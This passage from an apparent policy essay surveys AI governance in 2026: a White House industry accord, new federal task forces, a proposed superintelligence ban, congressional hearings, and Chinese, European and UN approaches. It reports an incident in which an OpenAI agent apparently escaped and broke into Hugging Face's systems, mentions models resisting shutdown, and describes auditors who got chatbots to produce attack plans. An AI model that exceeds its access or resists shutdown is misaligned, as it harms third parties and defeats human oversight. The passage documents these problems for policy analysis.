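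These executives see their newest models before almost anyone else, so they are well placed to describe what the models do, but their interests are mixed. A slower pace would delay revenue, but it could protect companies that are already ahead, and Musk's company would gain time if its rivals slowed more than it did. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, because outsiders could find something embarrassing.

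Some of their employees went further. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes two who endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the technology could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning, and NDTV reported in September that he left before his equity vested.

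People like these have contributory expertise in building or studying the models, and speaking against an employer's plans seldom helps a career. But they chose to speak, and colleagues who think the danger is remote have little reason to sign a statement, so a few signatures can't show how common the fear is inside the companies.

Trump repeatedly called such warnings a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* said it was apparent from the speech that he did not know "superintelligence" has a specific meaning in the field. He had renamed the technology because "artificial" sounded fake to him. Trump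 has advisers who could explain the July attack to him, but he has no technical knowledge himself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he sees the industry as vital for global competition and as an engine for the stock market, which gives him a political reason to doubt bad news.

David Sacks endorsed the executives' warnings and the idea of slowing down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. He was right in the sense that no law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to train a bigger model. He was also testing whether the executives meant what they said, since an executive risks little by asking for rules that the president will refuse.

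However, a company that slows down alone is like the careful state with a reckless rival in the game above. If several companies agreed to slow down together, they could run into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A government could solve both problems with a rule that binds everyone. Sacks's answer leaves the government out, which suits an investor who had spent a year fighting state regulation, though he could hold the same opinion without having any investments.

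### The White House Accord

On 29 September the executives came to lunch at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. AP later named Altman as OpenAI's signatory.

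The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They also agreed to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes the July attack fairly well. Trump had called the fear of such systems a hoax, but he signed a document that treats them as a problem to solve.

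An audit against the designer's intentions tests for loss of control but hardly for misuse. It would catch an agent that attacked Hugging Face when its designer hadn't intended it to, but not a model that did something dangerous because its designer wanted it to.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing. It seems to have no legal force of its own, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could give it some indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A company that advertised its compliance with the Accord and then skipped the audits would run a similar risk. But the FTC would have to be willing to bring a case against a company that had just signed an agreement with the president.

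At the ceremony, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies signed less than three weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. The weakness is that any signatory can stop complying whenever it likes, and the accord does not cover developers that did not sign, including Microsoft and every Chinese company.

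### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced an AI task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he told it to keep America in the lead and to protect "the interests" of all Americans. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The table gives the careers of the task force's four leaders from Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* and their duties from CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

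| Leader | Post | Earlier career | Main duty on the Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutor in New York | Carrying out the Accord, with the national cyber director |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Solicitor general of Virginia, Senate lawyer | Law enforcement and responsibility |
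| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Executive at Uber | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Critical infrastructure |

All four have law degrees, and Mint lists no AI research in any of their careers. Kupor helped build the investment firm that later became the largest known donor to the campaign against state AI laws. Vance and Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

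The White House released few details at first, so outsiders learned about the group's charter mainly from the press. The charter gives the group 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. It covers banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biological threats. The group is also to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. But Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the group's recommendations on the federal response are to rely on existing powers.

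The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the deadline runs from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if it runs from the group's first meeting on 15 October, which the White House gave as its formal start. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members adopted the charter at that meeting. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, to evaluate cyberattack and biological risks and the problem of "model control and accountability". Sacks, who had dismissed predictions of catastrophe a year earlier, will lead that study. The government already employed people at CAISI who had tested the models.

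The group also told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group cannot punish anyone itself. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, so a company that stayed silent could be punished only if it had broken an existing law.

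The members met again on 12 November. According to CNA, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The members also discussed how to get banks, power companies and similar businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of being sued. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December.

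Legal protection may matter less to AI companies than who reads the reports. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, because they would be less candid with the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. Trump's group gave the job of receiving AI companies' reports to Michael. Seven months earlier he had written the case for excluding Anthropic from military contracts, so Anthropic's staff might reasonably hesitate to tell him that a model had escaped.

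### Why an intelligence chief?

Clayton became director of national intelligence in August 2026 and called AI a "national security issue" in September. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had wanted a bigger role in evaluating advanced models, and his appointment to lead the force gave them one.

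One argument for putting the intelligence chief in charge of AI is that he can see what American agencies know about Chinese laboratories and foreign hackers, which nobody at an AI company can. Another is that he had already dealt with the competition with China as a prosecutor. In March 2026 his office in New York unsealed charges against three people accused of diverting American AI servers to China.

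He also has the rank to settle disputes. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" that the Force has to reconcile. A researcher without a seat in the Cabinet would struggle to do that. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports mostly positive reviews of him in Washington, including a description of him as "hyper-competent".

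The third argument is Clayton's experience as a regulator. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how officials can supervise companies that understand their own business better than the officials do. He has pointed to finance, where the commission and the Federal Reserve worked out models of risk together with the industry. But banks cooperate partly because regulators can fine them or restrict what they do. Between 2004 and 2008 the commission supervised the largest investment banks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman at the time, Christopher Cox, ended the programme during the financial crisis after concluding that voluntary regulation did not work. Clayton's comparison therefore supports giving somebody binding powers over AI companies, which Trump has ruled out.

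The first objection is that he knows little about AI. He earned an engineering degree in 1988, then made his career in law and finance. A good chairman can hire people who know more, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain, and a prosecutor is used to questioning expert witnesses. These points would count for more if the group's other leaders had the expertise he lacks.

The July attack also illustrates that intelligence agencies can see little when a developer loses control of an AI system. It began on OpenAI's own machines, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR worked out what had happened.

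Secrecy is a more serious problem. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which EPIC used to open the meetings of Schmidt's commission, doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal officials. It also lets the director of national intelligence exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses, if he decides national security requires it. The involvement of Sacks and Rice might give a campaign group grounds to sue, though a court would probably ask whether the two have a vote. The science council's risk study should be easier to examine, because the council is an advisory committee and normally has to hold public meetings.

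The agencies' surveillance powers are another concern. AI companies store enormous numbers of private conversations, and a report about someone trying to get around a model's safeguards may well include what that person typed. The 2015 law requires companies to remove personal details unrelated to the threat before they share information. If it lapsed, or if the Force designed a separate channel for AI companies without such a rule, domestic conversations could reach agencies whose main job is foreign intelligence. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the rules will be easier to write before the reports start arriving. The official who leads the Force also leads the agencies that might want the data.

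Clayton also announced some conclusions in advance, which is awkward. In September he rejected a pause, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy". He told The Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first was high. He may be right on both points. But a slower pace is one of the main options a risk study ought to examine, and Clayton, who will sign the report, had already rejected a pause, which is a strong form of that option.

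DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observes that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Trump also asked the group to deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Neither task is intelligence work. Biden had put his testers in a standards laboratory. By choosing an intelligence chief as chairman, Trump made a stronger claim that AI is a security matter, though he claimed fewer powers over the companies than Biden had.

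### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department set up a parallel Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities, writes guidance for prosecutors and acts as the department's link to Clayton's group. The task force also absorbed the team that the attorney general created in January to challenge state AI laws, so the same officials now pursue AI crime and sue states that regulate AI.

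The memorandum names the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or break other laws. That covers a gang that uses a model to steal money, but it fits the July attack badly, because federal hacking law mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to break into Hugging Face's systems. Prosecutors could look for recklessness or a false statement made afterwards, but a developer that was merely careless would probably face a greater risk from a civil suit by the victim.

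When the task force asks, the department's other offices are supposed to notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. Bracewell, a law firm that advises companies, expects this to slow investigations and give defence lawyers another office where they can argue their case. Central coordination could also keep prosecutors in different cities from taking opposite positions on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

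### A ban in Congress

In September 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow down. Oliphant (2026) considered this the strangest development of the month in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Senate began investigating OpenAI over the July attack, as International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reports.

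Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September, but a press release issued that day by Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming".

They would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

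The definition of superintelligence narrowed during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* required a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. A lawyer could argue that models already on sale in 2026 matched people at a broad range of tasks, so the first wording might have outlawed them. Both versions separately covered any system able to disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

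This definition would be hard to enforce in time. Developers usually find out what a model can do after training it, so by the time a tester proved that a system was superintelligent, someone would already have committed the crime. The department would need to use forecasts to decide which training runs to forbid, and experts disagree most about forecasts of this kind. The bill's pause partly deals with this by stopping development before anyone has to decide.

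In other respects the bill divides the work roughly as Dahl wanted. Elected members would decide that the country should not accept the risk of superintelligence, whatever the benefits, and scientists would advise on whether a particular system had reached it. The bill's opponents can reply with the race argument, since an American ban would not bind China. The sponsors would respond by seeking international agreements and using export controls, which would take years and might fail. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

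### Smaller steps

Democrats won control of Congress in November. AP describes several less drastic ideas: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to ensure that companies can still stop their own systems. By early December, the members had not agreed on any of these ideas or on whether federal law should override state law.

Incident reporting has the widest support, since Clayton's group is studying it too. Its effect would depend on details such as when the reporting period starts. If a law in July had given developers 72 hours from the attack to report it, OpenAI would have missed the deadline before it knew that its agents were involved. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI discovered this, the government would have heard by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The second rule is fairer, but it gives companies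 a reason not to look for incidents. A law could fix that by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep records.

Congress also obtained some evidence of its own on misuse. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok covertly. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that all four produced attack plans, including targets, dates and methods, in under 12 hours. Two produced plans for attacks with homemade bombs, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid with drones or firearms.

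The auditors didn't need any company's permission because they used products that anyone can buy. They showed that the safeguards failed, but they didn't measure how much the platforms add to the danger. That would require comparing the plans with what the same investigators could write in 12 hours with a search engine, and asking a bomb expert whether either set would work. The auditors also ran the tests in the spring, and companies have since replaced many of their models. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, called the threat "no longer theoretical" and promised to hold one of her first hearings on it.

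### Can senators trust the executives?

On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia about smuggled chips. He admitted that computers containing Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally but denied the company had knowingly broken export rules. Senators also asked about his relationship with a businesswoman whom press reports had linked to Chinese intelligence. He said that he did not believe she was a spy, that he had given her no sensitive information and that he had not told his board about her. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him "I don’t believe a single word that you say", as quoted in AP's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling*.

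Elizabeth Warren argued that Huang's conduct showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws. But the case for laws doesn't depend on whether Huang can be trusted. Nvidia sells the chips, and one executive's secrets are not evidence of whether Amodei or Altman describes a model honestly. A better reason for a law is that even an honest executive has a large financial stake, and the public cannot check what he says about an unreleased system. Senators' attitudes had also changed a good deal since 2023, when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would like to run the regulator.

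Sanders said the same week that the government should treat AI development as a national emergency. This is close to a textbook securitizing move, made on behalf of people who worry about losing control of AI rather than about China. One drawback, which he didn't mention, is that under current law the president declares national emergencies and chooses which emergency powers to use, and this president wanted to encourage superintelligence.

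Members were also considering a new Senate committee on AI, because the subject was split among existing committees. The Banking Committee had questioned Nvidia, and the Homeland Security Committee was preparing to take up terrorism. A single committee could hire technical staff and question the same companies consistently over time. The precedent is mixed, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy built up knowledge after 1946 but became a promoter of the industry it oversaw.

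Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, care more about whether hearings are public. Both have testified before Congress on technology, and both objected to Schumer's private forums in 2023. They blame the secrecy in part for the bills that failed afterwards, which is hard to prove because Republicans also walked away from the negotiations. Huang first gave lawmakers a long private interview, which left them frustrated. At the public hearing, he said a customer had stopped Nvidia's staff from inspecting some of its boxes of chips, and reporters could start checking his account the same day.

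## Outside the United States: China, the European Union and the international science panels

China also treats AI as a security matter, as the senators who asked Huang about smuggled chips assumed, but Chinese officials use "security" more broadly than American ones do. The European Union excludes national security from its AI law. Several groups of scientists are trying to give all these governments the same account of the evidence.

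### One vocabulary, three sets of documents

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to measure the differences. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 from the EU, the United States and China. The three they name as examples are the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order of October 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Their software moved a window of 15 terms through each set of texts and counted which terms appeared together. It treated expressions such as "high risk" as single terms. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

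NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts, for example, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows, "health" in 975, and both in 715. The published score implies about 7,400 windows, so the two words would appear together in about 213 of them by chance. The actual count is 3.4 times that, which gives a score of 0.52.

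Linking the terms that scored above zero produced a network for each government.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified bodies (which certify products) | Education, employment | Generated content, labelling |
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, evaluation |
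| What AI is, in Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system whose risks each sector manages | Infrastructure that the state must keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct cooperation even among governments that wanted to cooperate.

The European result fits the AI Act, which is largely a product-safety law. The American result is much weaker. The claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property depends heavily on the words "robustness" and "reliability", each of which seems to occur only once in the American texts, close to "safety". Each appears in exactly 15 windows, and a word that occurs once normally falls into 15 successive windows. "Finance", which the study presents as central to American policy, occurs six times.

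The Chinese network has a different problem. Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as the bridge between technical and political terms, but its betweenness, the usual measure of how far a term bridges a network, is 0.05, against 0.30 for "R&D" and 0.29 for "algorithm". They also set the software to keep some links to "AI" and "safety" that it would have discarded for other terms, which makes those two terms look better connected.

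The study acknowledges that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so part of the American network describes a policy that the country had already dropped. Word counts also cannot identify who claimed there was a threat, which audience accepted the claim and what powers followed. The study assumes from the start that all three governments have securitized AI.

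### China's broader idea of security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the old and new names of Britain's AISI would be hard to tell apart in translation. China's official definition of security is also broad. In 2014 Xi Jinping set out a "holistic" concept of national security that begins with political security, meaning above all the Communist Party's hold on power, and extends to the economy, culture, technology and society.

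The State Council, China's cabinet, applied similar thinking to AI in its 2017 development plan. It called AI a new focus of international competition, set the goal of leading the world by 2030, and warned that the technology could affect social stability. The 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In the Chinese texts, these controls belong to the same subject as cyberattacks, though an American official might consider much of this censorship.

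The other half of China's framing is technological self-reliance. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi asked for more effort on advanced chips and basic software, two areas where China depended on foreign suppliers. American export controls have strengthened his case, and Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further controls to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Of the four dangers, China's concern here is mainly dependence on a supplier that the state can't command.

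Xi also said at that session that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content, writes and enforces many of China's AI rules. A national standards committee, TC260, published an AI safety framework in 2024 that covers the possibility of losing control of future systems.

Some of the scientists who advise the Chinese government hold views similar to those expressed at the Bletchley Park summit. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chairs an official expert committee on AI governance. He and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Bengio and Hinton in writing a 2024 *Science* article on extreme risks from AI. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher from Xi'an, lectured the Politburo at the 2025 session. Chinese leaders therefore hear from people with contributory expertise,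 possibly more regularly than Trump does. But outsiders can't tell how much this advice affects decisions, and China has no independent court or opposition party that could demand to see it.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in 2024. The new talks began in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and a former hedge fund manager, led the American side.

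On 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". The next day, China's State Council published almost the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout (texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House claimed that both sides had agreed to Trump's term.

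Here two governments used different words for the same thing, which did less harm than the problem Guo and Zhang worry about, where governments use one word for different things. Trump's term could still cause confusion. Nobody has built a superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so an official who took the term literally could conclude that no "SI incident" had ever occurred.

More importantly, neither government said which incidents it would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

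Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. In November the United States still had no general federal requirement of this kind, so federal officials might have learned about an escaped agent from press reports. Even with such a requirement, officials might hesitate to tell a rival about an accident that showed how capable an unreleased model was.

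Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent widened the dialogue's aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Testing specialists, who are not usually part of trade negotiations, would have to do much of this work. Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and three days later Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

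Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" is loose enough to include an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a machine's list. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier in 2026, Trump's Department of War had refused Anthropic's limit on weapons that attack without a human decision.

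The agreement is still some evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which China will exploit any American restraint. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi described the competition as one in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers. But this view is convenient for the country that is behind, and he gives up little by agreeing to a sentence about human control until somebody can verify it.

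### Europe separates security from safety

Under the EU's founding treaties, each member state is responsible for its own national security. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, therefore exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This means a national intelligence agency may use live facial recognition in places where the act forbids the police to use it.

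Yet the act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over dangers that Washington would call national-security issues. The act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

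The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties with advice from a scientific panel of experts, who must have current technical knowledge and be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model with its own staff or outside experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

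On paper this is the strongest arrangement among the cases, because neither AISI nor CAISI can force a company to hand over anything. But the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Until August, the Commission could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos but could not penalise a refusal.

It was also unclear how far the act covered Mythos, because the act applies to models supplied on the EU market and Anthropic had given Mythos to about fifty organisations instead of selling it to the public. Supplying a model free of charge can still count, so coverage might depend on where those organisations used it and on what terms. A model that nobody sells in Europe can still be dangerous there, since someone in another country could use it to attack a European hospital.

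When the Commission requests information under the act, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. The US Commerce Department explained much less in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 without describing the danger. The European procedure takes longer, which could be a serious drawback if a model were already helping attackers.

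The division also separates experts who need each other's knowledge. The AI Office can hire machine-learning specialists, but the intelligence officers who know which criminals or foreign agencies want a dangerous model work for national governments. Unless those governments share what they know, the Commission may know little about who is likely to misuse a model, even if it understands the model well.

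### Reports that governments don't write

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a scientific report on AI safety that no single country would control. Bengio led the first full International AI Safety Report, which appeared before the 2025 Paris summit. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) counts 96 experts who contributed to the report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

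Governments could nominate advisers, but the independent writers had the final say over the contents. They did not limit themselves to peer-reviewed research, which would have left out much of the recent work in a field that changes every few months. They chose sources for their originality, influence and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Readers therefore depend more on the writers' judgement than they would under a stricter rule.

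The writers reported disagreements instead of voting on them or averaging experts' views. For example, they found broad agreement that people should judge openly available models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do, but they reported that experts disagree about how large that risk is. Their task was to summarise the evidence without recommending policies, which is close to what Dahl wanted.

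The best-known model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Its scientists try to reach agreement through repeated discussion and use standard phrases for degrees of likelihood when they can't be certain. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. The process is slow, but governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved. Bengio's group gave up that advantage so that it could work faster and more independently.

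The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General chose candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. This rule gives most of the world more of a voice than it has in Washington or Beijing, but it limits how many members can come from the two countries that build most frontier models.

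The UN panel publishes a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. It assesses existing research, so it can describe a dispute among scientists without settling it. Governments discuss the findings at a separate conference and do not edit them, though they could still influence the panel when they next vote on its members. American officials who reject the panel altogether can ignore its findings.

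### How well have experts predicted AI?

A government preparing for new models needs forecasts as well as a summary of the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, collects forecasts from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests on other subjects.

In 2022 it asked both groups when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer than the superforecasters, so expertise helped more here than Dahl would have expected, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

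The experts do not seem to have fully corrected the error. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks somewhat overstate AI's abilities, because companies train their models for tasks that are easy to score. An expert could underestimate AI's progress on mathematics problems and still be right about how soon it will run a hospital ward.

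A median also doesn't show how widely individual experts disagree. Bommasani notes that some expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. The two groups in the 2022 survey also disagreed much more about danger than about dates. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their minds.

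The mathematics forecast gives officials a reason to plan for capabilities arriving earlier than the median expert expects. It would be a mistake to apply the same correction to every estimate of catastrophe. People who misjudged how fast models would improve may have either overestimated or underestimated the danger, and there is no past extinction against which to test their estimates.

### Should a conference decide what scientists think?

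Rishi Bommasani, who studies AI policy at Stanford, thinks governments have no way to find out what AI researchers agree on. Thousands of papers produce evidence and Bengio's report summarises it, but in his view nobody forms a consensus about it. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, take on that task.

Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS try a year-round working group, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence, and debates on disputed subjects, with surveys of researchers before and after. He would begin with two technical questions that often delay policy: which evaluations to trust and how to choose thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed what that is. For thresholds, officials can measure computing power reliably,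 but it may be a poor guide to danger. Data on how people use a model could be more informative but are harder to get.

A working group of this kind could have helped in California, where Newsom rejected a size threshold but later signed a law that used one. Researchers could have told him which small models a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss, even if they disagreed about whether the state should regulate AI.

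Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business. He replies that peer review already helps a field decide what it believes, and that the conference has widened its scope many times. He tells those who think AI researchers disagree too much that climate scientists did too, and that opponents can sometimes agree on how to measure what they disagree about.

He acknowledges a harder problem, which is that authors looking for agreement tend to settle on expected outcomes they can quantify. Critics say this has led the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are also the risks that lead governments to call AI a national-security issue. The forecasting record adds to the difficulty, since a consensus statement written in 2022 would probably have told governments that they had several more years before AI could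 do olympiad mathematics.

Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money and that their staff attend in large numbers. He hopes to manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like the ones for reviewing papers. Those rules keep researchers from reviewing their colleagues' papers, which is little use when much of the profession works for companies with a stake in the answer. A conference of machine-learning researchers also has few virologists or intelligence analysts, so it would be better at judging whether a test is sound than what a terrorist could do with a model that failed it.

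### Briefings and hearings

Some governments have heard directly from AI companies instead of the science panels. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace, on risks that AI could pose to everyone. The setting strongly framed AI as a security issue because, in the terms of securitization theory, the two executives' audience was the only one that can authorise sanctions or military force on behalf of the UN.

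The UN Security Council was poorly placed to check what invited speakers told it. Members mostly respond to such briefings with prepared statements, and the council cannot make an executive hand over documents. It could in principle pass a binding resolution, but the United States and China can each veto one, and Trump opposed a slowdown.

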